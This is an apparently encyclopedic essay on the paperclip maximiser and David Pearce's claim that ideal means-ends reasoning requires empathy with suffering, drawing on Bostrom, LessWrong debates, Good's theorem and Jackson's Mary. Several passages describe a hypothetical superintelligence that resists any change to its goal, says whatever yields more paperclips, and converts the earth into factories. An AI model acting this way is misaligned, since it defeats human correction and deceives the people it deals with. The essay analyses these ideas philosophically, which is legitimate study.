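# Does Good Means-Ends Reasoning Require Empathy with Suffering? The Paperclip Maximiser and Its Critics

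## The paperclip maximiser and the dispute about suffering

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary agent that wants only paperclips and always takes the action it expects to lead to the most of them. Philosophers and AI researchers, who often call it Clippy, use it to think about what a very capable mind would do with a goal that no human shares. The usual conclusion is that such a mind could be extremely good at getting what it wants without caring about anyone.

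The philosopher David Pearce and a few others think the standard moral is wrong. They argue that an ideally rational agent would need to understand the world fully, including suffering, and that nobody who fully understood suffering would cause it to make paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who did much to popularise the example, replies that the agent can predict everything about suffering without feeling it or caring about it.

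The case against the paperclip maximiser depends on the claim that good planning requires empathy. That is much stronger than the claim that empathy helps with good planning, which is plausible because people rely on fellow feeling all the time to guess what others will do.

### Origins

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the example into print in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which warned readers against assuming that artificial minds would have humanlike motives. He wrote that a superintelligence might serve humanity with no wish to rebel, or it might have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and resist with all its power any attempt to change that goal. Later in the essay, he described how this could happen if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing the goal system. The machine would start turning the earth,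 and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. The agent in his example is therefore, by stipulation, better than humans at dealing with people as well as at making paperclips.

Yudkowsky had used the same image in March 2003 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, some months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that summer. The wiki entry *paperclip maximizer* on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, credits Yudkowsky with the first mention. But authors usually finish conference papers well before presenting them, so the dates do not settle who thought of paperclips first. The two men also had different accidents in mind. Many readers took the story to be about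 a machine whose makers told it to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a machine whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on an aim that looks completely arbitrary to humans. The difference hardly matters to the dispute about suffering, since the agent ends up wanting only paperclips either way.

### What the agent does

Write $P(o \mid a)$ for the probability that outcome $o$ follows if the agent takes action $a$, and $N(o)$ for the number of paperclips in that outcome. The agent's choice is then

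$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, N(o)$$

For each available action, the maximiser multiplies the number of paperclips in every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest total.

Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of yielding 1,000 paperclips and otherwise yields none, so its expected yield is 900. A riskier plan has a 10% chance of yielding 20,000, for an expected yield of 2,000, so the agent chooses it. If the riskier plan also means working a whole town to exhaustion, its expected yield stays the same. It could change if exhausted workers made defective clips or burned down the factory, but then their suffering would matter only through its effect on the probabilities of making more or fewer paperclips. The agent may know a great deal about suffering as a cause of such changes, even though $N$ has no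 term for suffering itself.

$N$ is the agent's utility function, the formal ranking of outcomes by how well they meet its goal. *Paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopedia entry by Yudkowsky and others, multiplies the number of paperclips by the number of seconds each one lasts, so a clip that lasts twice as long is worth twice as much. The entry adds that the agent's calculations can be imperfect, as long as it prefers, of any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

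### Intelligence and goals

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Clippy's final goal is paperclips. Steel, electricity, money and human goodwill are instrumental goals, and Clippy will drop any of them when it stops helping to make paperclips.

Philosophers make a related distinction between instrumental rationality, which is skill at choosing the means that best serve whatever final goals one has, and epistemic rationality, which is skill at forming accurate beliefs from evidence. In practice, instrumental rationality depends heavily on epistemic rationality, because plans based on false beliefs tend to fail. Pearce and his allies emphasise this dependence.

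Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the lesson of the paperclips into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that possible agents can combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is roughly instrumental rationality together with the forecasting it needs.

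The "more or less" covers some exceptions. A very stupid system might not have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal. An agent may also need some processing power before a goal can affect its decisions at all, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it could rewrite itself. None of these exceptions applies to making paperclips, which is a very simple goal. Bostrom was also claiming only that the combinations are possible, not that it would be easy to give a superintelligence whichever goal its makers liked.

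The ancestor of the thesis is David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who called reason the slave of the passions. Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act; some desire has to be there too. If he was right, learning could not by itself hand Clippy a new final goal, since learning only supplies beliefs. But Bostrom did not want the thesis to stand or fall with Hume, and he gave three ways in which it could be true even if some beliefs do motivate on their own:

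- The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever pull those beliefs exert.
- An agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring beliefs of that sort.
- Someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to what people call beliefs and desires, and still point it at any goal they chose.

He also deliberately kept the word "rationality" out of the thesis, because some philosophers use it to mean more than good planning. He argued that even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them, an agent could reason perfectly from ends to means and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. This makes the thesis harder to refute, partly because it narrows what the thesis is about. A critic can still argue that lacking this faculty would also make the agent a worse planner, as Pearce's side went on to do.

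### The exchange of 2013

The argument about suffering began in the comments under *Decision Theory FAQ*, a primer on LessWrong by crazy88 (2013) and a co-author. The primer explained normative decision theory, the study of what a perfectly rational agent with unlimited computing power would choose. On the usual account, it would choose the action with the highest expected utility. They added that utility here represents only what an agent prefers, not happiness. In one of their examples, a diner called Jane ordered a hamburger. Pearce, a vegan who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering, objected to a model of rational choice that left out the cow. His website, HedWeb, later collected his side of the exchange as *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014).

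LessWrong's regulars mostly answered that rationality is about believing true things and getting what you want, and does not determine what you should want. One participant argued that, for his conclusion to follow, Pearce had to show that there is "some stage at which a fact grabs control of a mind", however the mind's builders put it together. The paperclip maximiser was the obvious test case.

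Pearce first imagined a paperclip maximiser as a human. He suggested that conditioning, indoctrination and electrodes in the brain's reward centres could make paperclips seem supremely valuable to a person. But cutting the pathways that link this person's pleasure centres to his thoughts of paperclips would end the fascination. An intelligent paperclip fetishist who learned some basic neuroscience would see that the value had never been in the paperclips.

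Yudkowsky replied that this misdescribes his agent, which has no pleasure or pain to disconnect. The agent has a good model of which actions lead to which states of the world, and it outputs the action that leads to the most expected paperclips. It applies the same test when it considers modifying itself. It also has no notion that its goal ought to be non-arbitrary, so the objection that paperclips are an odd thing to want would not affect it.

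Another participant made the same correction by imagining a human asking Clippy whether it has ever thought about the beauty of joy and the horrors of torture. In the more accurate version of the scene, Clippy ignores the question and carries on, or says whatever would lead to the most paperclips, whether or not that reflects anything going on inside it. In the tempting but less accurate version, Clippy asks in return whether the human has ever thought about the beauty of paperclips.

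Yudkowsky also offered a short argument that nobody could rule such an agent out. To do so, one would have to show that a superintelligence could not work out how many paperclips different actions would produce. If it can work that out, a builder can make a paperclip maximiser by connecting the answer to a motor output. A follow-up comment split the ability into three: predicting how many paperclips a given action would produce, searching for plans that would produce unusually many, and working out which possible minds would be good at these tasks. Each requires answering a factual question, and it is odd to claim that a superintelligence could not do that. One sympathetic reader thought the argument needed more work, because getting usable knowledge out of a general AI is not trivial.

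It is a good argument, probably the best on Yudkowsky's side of the thread. But it assumes that an agent can acquire all this knowledge without the knowledge changing what it does, which Pearce denied. He accepted that an unconscious machine could make paperclips, but not that a machine could do so while understanding what it is like to be in pain. A machine that stumbled on consciousness, he wrote, would have made "a momentous ontological discovery about the natural world", and he asked how its utility function could then stay the same. He said that anyone not profoundly disturbed by torture simply had not understood it. Yudkowsky answered that the agent could model happiness completely without having any.

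Someone had claimed that an agent with maximal instrumental rationality would have to understand everything. In response, a participant with the username GloriaSidorum asked readers to imagine two beings, M and N. M has maximal instrumental rationality, and N has everything that M has except empathetic understanding. GloriaSidorum asked why M would then have more instrumental rationality than N.

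The question is useful because it can be answered without judging N morally. The answer depends on whether there is some task at which M would succeed and N would fail for lack of empathy. The task could be making paperclips, reducing suffering, or, to use GloriaSidorum's examples, sorting pebbles or spreading Communism. If such a task exists, Pearce's side has some support. If none exists, means-ends reasoning does not require empathy, though empathy may still be admirable and may be how humans happen to do such reasoning.

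### Three meanings of "understand"

Much of the thread consists of people using "understand" in different ways. One participant separated three senses, each of which includes the one before:

- **Predictive understanding** is the ability to model a state such as suffering and foresee its causes and effects. A doctor who has never had a serious burn can still know what a burned patient will do, say and need.
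- **Experiential understanding** adds knowledge of what the state feels like. The philosophers' word for the felt character of an experience, such as how pain hurts, is a quale (plural qualia). A doctor who has also been badly burned knows the quale.
- **Empathetic understanding** adds sharing the other's feeling and being moved by it. This doctor winces too, and wants the patient's pain to stop.

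The participant was willing to count experiential understanding as part of what people ordinarily mean by the word, but thought the empathetic sense was too much of a stretch, since someone might know every quale another creature is having and still not care. The participant later said that "sympathizing" would have been a better word for this last sense, because "empathize" can mean either knowing a feeling or sharing it, an ambiguity that causes trouble throughout the debate.

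ArisKatsaris, another participant, concluded that the dispute was entirely about words, because someone who defines "understanding" to include suffering when others suffer is not disagreeing with people who use it to mean modelling and predicting. Pearce answered that he wanted knowledge that modelling and predicting cannot provide, and that this did not commit him to any view about morality. To understand bats, for instance, one would have to know what echolocation is like for a bat.

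ArisKatsaris had a point, because part of the dispute is verbal. A participant called whowhowho said that to understand suffering empathetically is to suffer along with the sufferer, and that an empath would therefore not cause suffering, all else being equal. An opponent agreed at once that Clippy could not have *that* sort of understanding and be indifferent to causing suffering, since the definition rules this out. Agreeing did not weaken the opponent's position, because the definition leaves open whether Clippy would ever need that sort of understanding. That question is not verbal. It depends on whether an agent with only predictive understanding would end up with fewer paperclips than it could have had.

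### Full-spectrum and narrow superintelligence

Pearce uses the term "full-spectrum superintelligence" for a mind that surpasses humans in its grasp of both third-person facts, which physics and neuroscience study, and first-person facts about what experiences are like for whoever has them. It does not favour its own point of view over anyone else's. Pearce thinks of this as an extension of the mind-reading ability that helped to drive the evolution of human intelligence.

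The usual Clippy does not meet this standard. In Pearce's view, an agent that does not know what agony is like is ignorant of a fundamental feature of the natural world, and he wondered whether it deserved to be called a superintelligence or was "just polymorphic malware". He thought it would not help to say that Clippy could come to know about agony if it tried. He compared it to someone building a perpetual motion machine, who could in principle come to understand the second law of thermodynamics but would then stop building.

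But Pearce also conceded, in a comment in the HedWeb collection, that one can imagine "narrow" superintelligences turning cows and humans alike into paperclips, or into something worse, "without insight into the first-person significance of what they are doing". So he did not deny that something could behave as Bostrom's machine does. He also did not think that a full-spectrum superintelligence would be safe for humans as they are. He doubted that it would turn people into paperclips or wilfully cause them to suffer, but he could not rule out that it would convert them into matter optimised for bliss.

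After this concession, the two sides disagree about less than the tone of the thread suggests. Both accept that a powerful optimiser might destroy everyone without any concern for them. They differ over whether failing to understand what suffering is like would also make it worse at achieving its goals. If the narrow machine is just as good at getting paperclips, then "narrow" describes only what it fails to appreciate, not its means-ends reasoning, and Bostrom's thesis stands. For Pearce to be right, either the narrow machine must be a worse planner than a full-spectrum one, or "rational" must mean something more than good planning.

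### The argument in steps

Nobody in the thread set out the case against the paperclip maximiser in one place. Assembled from what Pearce and his allies wrote, it goes like this:

1. The best possible planner must understand everything, since it cannot know in advance which piece of knowledge will turn out to be useful.
2. Understanding suffering means feeling it. A mind with all the facts about nerves and behaviour would still not know that pain hurts.
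3. Whoever feels suffering is moved to stop it, because being disturbing is part of what agony is.
4. That motive would displace the goal of making paperclips.

If all four claims are true, the best possible planner would not be a paperclip maximiser, or would not remain one. The argument needs all four. Someone might accept that Clippy must learn everything but deny that learning about pain involves being in pain. Someone else might accept that Clippy would feel the pain and be moved by it, but still expect it to keep making paperclips, because people do things that hurt when they want the result enough.

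The word "understand" also has to mean the same thing in every step. Step 1 is plausible if it refers to predictive understanding, since a planner that cannot foresee how people in pain will behave will make mistakes. Step 3 is plausible if it refers to empathetic understanding, which includes being moved. Step 2 is supposed to connect the two, but it mentions only feeling, which is closest to the experiential sense. The argument therefore has to justify two moves, from predicting to feeling and from feeling to caring.

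Pearce also makes a claim that does not depend on any of these steps. He holds that rationality itself demands impartiality. In his view, an ideally rational agent would take a God's-eye view, give weight to every creature's preferences, and act on the stronger preference over the weaker one, no matter whose it is. The weights need not be equal; a mosquito counts for less than a pig. He thinks that favouring a preference because it is one's own is a mistake about the world, like putting the earth at the centre of the universe, and that one can see this without believing in objective moral facts.

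An agent could meet that demand without feeling anything. When GloriaSidorum asked about M and N, a defender of empathy replied that perfect empathy and a systematic rule of satisfying the stronger preference are different routes to maximal instrumental rationality, and that they lead to the same outcomes. This is a strange concession for a defender of empathy, because it implies that N, if given the rule, would be as rational as M without any fellow feeling. The dispute then depends on whether a rule about other creatures' preferences is part of instrumental rationality. GloriaSidorum thought it was not, and defined instrumentally rational beings as better at fulfilling whatever utility function they have, but no better at choosing a good one.

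## Whether the best planner would need to know everything

The fullest case for the first step came from whowhowho, in reply to GloriaSidorum's question about M and N. To become as effective as possible, Clippy has to examine everything and keep whatever helps. It will eventually examine qualia, because it cannot prove in advance that knowing how pain feels will never help it make a paperclip. Clippy probably cannot understand qualia without empathy, whowhowho added.

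People often find uses for knowledge that looked useless. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before anyone used them to encrypt messages, and an agent that had dismissed number theory would have missed that application.

GloriaSidorum replied that an agent gathers information to predict better, so it needs only statements with predictive power. One example involved imaginary creatures who sort pebbles into heaps and think some heap sizes are correct and others incorrect. Clippy would need to know at most that these pebble-sorters scatter heaps of 91, not that a heap of 91 is incorrect. Similarly, it would need to know that humans who experience certain things try to avoid experiencing more of them, and it might know that without any fellow feeling.

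In reply, whowhowho said that GloriaSidorum was only guessing about what a superintelligence would need, but then admitted to guessing too. A better answer was that knowing *why* someone avoids something has more predictive power than knowing only that they do, because it helps answer questions about what would happen if things were different.

### What information is worth

Decision theorists can calculate the value of a piece of information before anyone has it. Suppose Clippy can either automate a factory, which yields 60 paperclips for certain, or hire people. Hiring yields 100 paperclips if the workers tolerate the conditions and none if they strike. Clippy thinks both outcomes are equally likely, so hiring has an expected yield of 50 paperclips, and Clippy automates.

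Now suppose Clippy can find out beforehand whether these people would strike. Half the time it will learn that they would put up with the conditions, so it will hire them and get 100 paperclips. The other half of the time it will learn that they would strike, so it will automate and get 60. On average it gets 80. The information is worth 20 paperclips, so Clippy should get it if doing so uses fewer than 20.

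Clippy can work out the value of learning an answer without already knowing it. It needs only a list of the possible answers, a probability for each, and a plan for what to do in each case. It therefore does not need an oracle, at least when it can list what it might find out. It can also tell that learning the colour of the workers' front doors is worthless if the colour would not change its choice.

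In a three-page note in 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved the general result that someone who looks at free evidence before choosing can never expect to do worse than someone who ignores it, and can often expect to do better (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). He was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A gambler can estimate a racehorse's chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact plus everything else the gambler knows about the race. Each estimate may be correct relative to its evidence, so the puzzle is why the gambler should bet using the second.

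Write $P(H_i)$ for the agent's probability that hypothesis $H_i$ is true, and $u_{ij}$ for the utility of act $A_j$ if it is. An agent that chooses straight away can expect

$$\max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

An agent that first makes an observation, with possible results $E_k$, will update its probabilities and then choose the best act for whichever result it got. Before looking, it can expect

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j \sum_i P(H_i \mid E_k)\,u_{ij}$$

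The factory shows why the second quantity is never smaller than the first. Multiply each yield by the probability of its column:

| | They tolerate the conditions | They strike | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Hire people | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Best in each column | 50 | 30 | 80 |

An agent that chooses now must pick one row, so the most it can expect is 60. An agent that chooses after looking can take the larger figure in each column, which comes to 80. Looking first never lowers the expected total, however many acts and results there are, because the agent can still pick the same row in every column. The gain is zero if one act is best whatever the result.

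Others saw this before Good. Torsell credits the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson with a closely related argument in 1931, and the statistician L. J. Savage with an independent proof in 1954. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved a version before either of them, in a note that his editors published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. The editors' preamble presents the theorem as the reason people should keep making new observations, which makes it about the best support available for whowhowho's view.

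### The conditions on Good's theorem

The theorem holds only if gathering the evidence uses none of the agent's time or resources. The agent must also update correctly, which for Good meant conditionalising: when it learns something, it adopts the probabilities it had previously assigned on the supposition that this was true. It must then choose the best act by those probabilities and the same goals as before. Finally, investigating must not change what the agent's options would lead to. If the workers notice Clippy investigating them and become more likely to strike, the calculation no longer applies.

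A blog post, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who prefers the novel for its suspense. Someone offers to tell the reader who committed the crime. The information is free and would lead the reader to pick the biography, but the reader is better off refusing it. Wheeler reports that, according to Bayesian lore, such cases are not real exceptions to the theorem because the learning had a hidden cost.

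Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to agents whose evidence is uncertain. But Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, found that it does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as one that puts the chance of a strike between 30% and 70% but has no more exact estimate.

The requirement that evidence be free is the biggest problem for exhaustive inquiry. Examining everything takes time, energy and computing hardware that Clippy could have used to make paperclips. If a study of the workers uses resources that would have made 25 paperclips, Clippy can expect to end up with 55 paperclips with the study and 60 without it. A planner whose inquiries use up resources does best by investigating only what looks likely to be worth the effort. This leaves a great deal unexamined, so the planner will sometimes miss something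 useful.

A defender of the argument can reply that an ideal superintelligence has no such cognitive limits, as some have claimed. If learning takes no resources and has no limit, Clippy has no reason to turn down any fact, including facts about pain. This supports the argument's first step, but the argument also needs that knowledge to make Clippy a better planner, and most of what it learns may not help it plan.

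The condition in Good's theorem that Clippy's goals stay the same is also awkward for Pearce's side. On this argument, Clippy should examine pain because knowledge that takes no resources to acquire cannot lower the number of paperclips Clippy expects to make. But Pearce's side thinks Clippy would stop wanting paperclips after examining pain, in which case the theorem does not guarantee that result.

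### What M would have to do better than N

If Good's conditions hold, M, with its extra empathetic understanding, can expect to do at least as well as N. M will do better only if what it has felt leads it to make some decision differently and more successfully.

In the factory, N might interview the workers, look up past strikes and measure how tired people get on a twelve-hour shift. M might do all that and also feel what the shift is like. If both end up certain of the same correct answer, both can expect 80 paperclips. The information is worth 20 paperclips to either agent, because how Clippy learned it doesn't affect whether the workers strike.

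The result can differ if forecasts are fallible. Suppose a forecast is right with probability $q$, whichever outcome it predicts. When it predicts that people will stay, Clippy hires them and expects $100q$ paperclips. When it predicts a strike, Clippy automates and gets 60. Each prediction comes up half the time, so Clippy expects $50q + 30$ overall, and the forecast is worth $50q - 30$ paperclips, provided that $q$ is at least 0.6. A forecast that is right 80% of the time is worth 10 paperclips, and one that is right 90% of the time is worth 15. At 60% it is worth nothing, because hiring people when it predicts they will stay yields no more than automating.

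So if feeling what the workers feel raised M's accuracy from 80% to 90%, M would gain 5 paperclips and be the better planner. But N could gain the same 5 from a better questionnaire. Felt knowledge is worth more than measured knowledge only if it answers some question about the world more accurately, or with less time or effort, than N could by other means, and the answer matters to a decision. This may well be true of humans, who can imagine a long shift in a few seconds and have no time to run a survey. But empathy would be a requirement only if some useful prediction could not be made by any amount of measuring and modelling.

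We can use the same factory to test the point about counterfactuals. Suppose people strike because of the heat, and fans costing 10 paperclips would keep them all at work. A planner that knows this hires people, buys the fans and gets 90 paperclips for certain, which beats the 80 it could expect from knowing only whether a strike was coming. So whowhowho was right that knowing why people strike is worth more than knowing whether they will. But the planner needs to know only that heat causes strikes and fans prevent them, which N can find out with a thermometer and a few trials.

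A better version of the argument, which nobody in the thread made, is that Clippy may have underestimated the value of feeling pain. To estimate that value, Clippy had to list what it might learn. An agent that has never felt anything may be unable to make that list, much as nobody before Newton could have estimated the value of learning calculus. A careful agent might want to investigate for that reason alone. But this only gives Clippy a reason to be curious, and the argument's defender still needs to say which prediction would improve. That depends partly on whether knowing how pain feels is a distinct kind of knowledge.

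### Full information and a person's good

Several philosophers' accounts of rational desire require full information, and these accounts seem at first to support whowhowho. Richard Brandt, in a 1979 book, called a desire rational if the person would still have it after repeatedly bringing the relevant facts to mind in an "ideally vivid" way. Vividness matters because a smoker may know the statistics about lung cancer for years and lose the craving only after picturing the disease in detail.

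Peter Railton held that what is good for someone is what a fully and vividly informed version of that person, who made no mistakes in reasoning, would want the actual person to want or pursue. Treating the informed person as an adviser in this way avoids some silly results. A fully informed tourist would have no use for a map, but would want the actual, lost tourist to have one. Rosati (1995) criticised theories of this type, calling them "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

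According to Loeb (1995), the theories combine the ideas that a person's good must have something to do with what moves that person and that people's motives improve when they know the facts. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Someone else might have no desire for pineapple but would love it after one bite. The informed version of each person has to know what the options would be like, and for pineapple that seems to mean knowing the taste.

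In 1994 Sobel, who defends the use of informed desires against some critics, strongly challenged its defenders on whether an adviser can get this knowledge from reports. The LessWrong user gwern reconstructed his argument in *Against utilitarianism*. If the adviser only hears about the possible lives, it may miss whatever can be learned only by living them. If it lives them one after another, the earlier lives affect how the later ones seem. For example, someone who has fallen in love in one life can't do so for the first time in the next. The adviser could forget each life before starting another, but then it may reach a different verdict at each stage, with no way to tell which one counts. According to Murphy (1999), Sobel's underlying complaint was that these theories remove limitations that do a lot to shape people's capacity to value things.

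Some of the replies in *Against utilitarianism* are convincing. The argument seems to require an adviser that never makes a mistake, and gwern suggested dropping that requirement, since any moral system might err somewhere. Anton Tupa argued in a 2006 doctoral thesis that an adviser could judge a life flawlessly from facts alone, without taking the point of view of the person living it. One commenter imagined two people who each live for a single day. Alice spends hers reading a good book, and Bob spends his losing a fight with angry baboons. Nobody needs to live both days to know which to recommend. The example hardly settles close cases, but it shows that an adviser can learn a lot from reports.

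Living through an experience can also make the adviser worse. In a comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post about using such advisers to work out what people really want, Yudkowsky pointed out that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea. He did not want his adviser to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. He preferred an adviser that modelled how his present values would judge possible experiences, without "direct empathy", by which he meant adopting a future self's urges as equally strong urges of its own.

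Rosati's objection bears more directly on empathy. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, described a person who lacks empathy and freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how uncomfortable this makes the friends, her adviser must empathise with them. But then the adviser may want things for her that she does not care about. She may have no more reason to follow its wishes than someone who hates chocolate has to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want one. Rosati also doubted that any adviser could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness and still have enough personality to prefer one. Norlin thought Rosati had shown this to be puzzling but not impossible. He also noted that her objections would not apply to a theory that defined full information as everything the person was capable of knowing.

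### What these theories imply for Clippy

All these theories are about what is good for a person, so experience matters a great deal in them. A marriage or a pineapple is good for someone largely because of what it is like for that person. Clippy's goal, by contrast, does not depend on what anything feels like.

If Clippy has a good in this sense, it is whatever a fully informed Clippy would want the actual Clippy to pursue. That adviser would know whether the workers were going to strike and what the fans would do, and as long as it still wanted paperclips, it would pass on whatever helped make them. If empathy had changed what the adviser wanted, Clippy would be in the position of Rosati's tactless friend and could reasonably ask why it should listen. On the more modest definition that Norlin mentions, a Clippy that could not feel anything would not count as missing information about pain,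 since it would already know everything it could know.

On these theories, the workers have advisers too, and a worker's adviser would presumably warn against a job at Clippy's factory. But this is a fact about what is good for the worker, which Clippy can know and use to predict who will quit. Railton did not think that such knowledge had to move a rational agent. His *Moral Realism* (1986) discusses Hume's Sensible Knave, who cheats whenever it benefits him. The Knave understands justice well enough to tell just people from people who only seem just, and he relies on the difference in his schemes. He can agree that his own attitude is unjust and ask, "But what is that to me?" This does not refute Pearce, who was talking about agony rather than the concept of justice, but it means that someone can hold a full-information theory without accepting that full understanding compels anyone to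 care.

The theories do help Pearce's side when an agent's goal is that people's lives should feel good to them. Such an agent has to compare experiences, and if reports leave out something about what those experiences are like, relying on them will sometimes lead it to choose the wrong lives. Yudkowsky admitted in his comment that he had no good idea how an adviser without conscious experiences could have values about conscious experiences. If nobody can solve that problem, M would beat N at some tasks, and GloriaSidorum's question would have an answer for goals of this kind. Clippy would not have the problem, because it only has to count paperclips.

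## Whether suffering can be understood without being felt

The argument against Clippy now requires that an agent can learn something about suffering only by suffering. If so, an agent that had studied pain for centuries without ever feeling it would still lack knowledge that might improve its plans. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether experience teaches anything that study cannot, though their examples have mostly been bats and colours rather than suffering.

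### Nagel's bat and Jackson's Mary

In a 1974 paper, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. Many bats find their way in the dark by emitting high-pitched cries and listening for the echoes. A zoologist can study this in any amount of detail. Nagel could also imagine having webbed arms, hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects by mouth, but he pointed out that this would tell him only what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. He thought that there are facts about this, and that humans may be too different from bats ever to grasp them.

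Nagel thought that nobody yet understood how minds could be purely physical, but he did not conclude that they weren't. Near the end of the paper he proposed trying to describe experiences without relying on empathy or imagination, in terms that creatures unable to have those experiences could follow. He expected such descriptions to leave something out, but if they worked at all, Clippy could learn part of what pain is like by reading about it.

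The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson published a more pointed argument in 1982. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from a black-and-white television. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's eyes and brains when they look at a ripe tomato and why they then say "red". One day she leaves the room and sees a tomato for herself. Jackson argued as follows:

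1. Before her release, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she sees red, she learns a new fact about it: what seeing red is like.
3. So some facts are not physical facts.

Philosophers call this the knowledge argument. If it works, it refutes physicalism, the view that the physical facts are all the facts there are.

The argument seems to work at least as well for pain. Imagine a neurologist whose pain nerves have never functioned but who knows every physical fact about pain, including which nerve endings respond to a burn, how the signal reaches the brain, and what burned people do and say. A surgeon then repairs her nerves, and she puts her hand on a hot stove. It is hard to believe that she would learn nothing. One of Pearce's allies in the LessWrong thread similarly argued that Clippy might work out that a stimulus produces a certain response without knowing that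 pain hurts.

But the story supports Pearce less than it seems to. Mary knows every physical fact, so she can already predict how people will react to seeing red, including her own gasp when she first sees it. The neurologist can likewise predict how burned people will behave. If Jackson was right, both have complete predictive understanding and lack only experiential understanding, which a planner whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no use for.

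In 1982, Jackson thought that qualia have no effects on the physical world. If so, knowing about qualia could not help anyone make paperclips, which are physical objects. He later gave up the knowledge argument, partly because he came to doubt that Mary could know about a quality that had no effect on her.

### What Mary gains

Physicalists have to explain why Mary seems to learn something. Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, denied that she does. In his 1991 version of the story, Mary's captors try to trick her by showing her a blue banana. She isn't fooled, because she knows exactly how blue and yellow things would affect her nervous system and can tell which effects she is having. Dennett thought people expect Mary to be surprised because they imagine her knowing a great deal rather than everything, which is much harder to imagine. If he was right, a Clippy that knew all the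 physical facts about pain would have nothing left to learn about it. It is hard to believe that Clippy would learn nothing from a first burn, though Dennett would have expected that reaction.

In a 1988 paper, David Lewis accepted that Mary gains something but denied that it is a fact. He thought she gains the ability to remember seeing red, to imagine seeing it, and to recognise the experience when it comes again. Lessons in a black-and-white room could not have given her these abilities, just as a book cannot teach someone to ride a bicycle. On this view, the neurologist who burns her hand also gains abilities, but she already knew every fact about pain.

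A Clippy that has never felt pain would then know every fact about pain. It could still be a worse planner, since planners use abilities as well as facts, and imagining a burn may be a quick way to guess what a burned person will do. But recognising pain in other people is a different ability from recognising it in oneself, and Clippy could recognise it in others from their faces, wounds and stress hormones.

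Lewis also doubted that experience was the only way to get the abilities. Seeing red changes Mary's brain, and he thought that neurosurgery far more precise than any now possible might make the same change without her seeing red. So Clippy might learn what pain is like without ever having been in pain.

Lewis's account is probably incomplete. Earl Conee, an American philosopher, objected in 1994 that a Mary with no visual imagination would still know what red looks like while she was looking at something red. Similarly, someone in the middle of a first migraine surely knows what it is like, even if they can't recall the feeling a week later.

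Other philosophers, including Brian Loar in a 1990 paper, held that Mary gains a new concept of a fact she already knew. A patient who knows that paracetamol relieves headaches may later learn to call the same drug acetaminophen, and then has a second way to think about it. Similarly, Mary already knew about the brain state that people are in when they see red. Once she has been in it herself, she can also think of it as *this* experience.

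Lacking a concept can lead to mistakes. A patient whose doctor has told them to avoid acetaminophen may take paracetamol if they don't know that the two are the same drug. But this kind of mistake requires having information under one name and failing to use it under the other. Clippy can't have information about pain stored only under the felt concept, because it lacks that concept. It would still have to interpret what people say, such as that an injury feels like a burn but deeper. It could presumably do so by learning what else people describe that way and how they behave when those things happen to them.

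### Knowledge as ruling out possibilities

Yudkowsky's reply to Pearce assumes that knowing about the world means using evidence to narrow down the states it might be in. On this view, an agent understands something well if it can predict it efficiently.

Yudkowsky used Pearce himself as the example. In this account, Pearce's mind runs on pleasure and pain, and his picture of himself contains elements whose workings he cannot see. These elements carry coded instructions that make his brain feel or want certain things. Clippy could work out how they operate. It would know exactly how much Pearce would want happiness and why he would write papers saying that happiness cannot be put into words. Nothing about happiness would surprise it later. It would lack only the circuits that carry out the instructions, so it would not be happy itself or sympathise with Pearce.

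Yudkowsky thought it would be arbitrary to define this as a lack of knowledge, and argued that the definition would apply to Pearce too. Suppose a sentient paperclip maximiser has an experience that makes it want paperclips above all else. By Pearce's standard, nobody could know what that experience is like without feeling the same compulsion. Pearce doesn't feel it, so he could not claim to understand the sentient paperclipper. Another participant pointed out the absurd consequence that anyone who met and fully understood such an agent would have to start making paperclips.

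Yudkowsky also explained why Clippy's knowledge *seems* incomplete. When people imagine Clippy's mind, they leave out the element that, in their own minds, represents knowing what happiness is like, so they feel that something is missing. They cannot see how this element works, so no description of its parts seems to add up to it. He said that people who rejected the details of this account should still not be confident that it was wrong, since they did not know why happiness feels so compelling.

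Lewis had used a similar idea of information to say that Jackson's argument depends on there being possibilities that are physically identical but differ in how things feel. Someone who had ruled out every physical alternative would then still have possibilities left to rule out.

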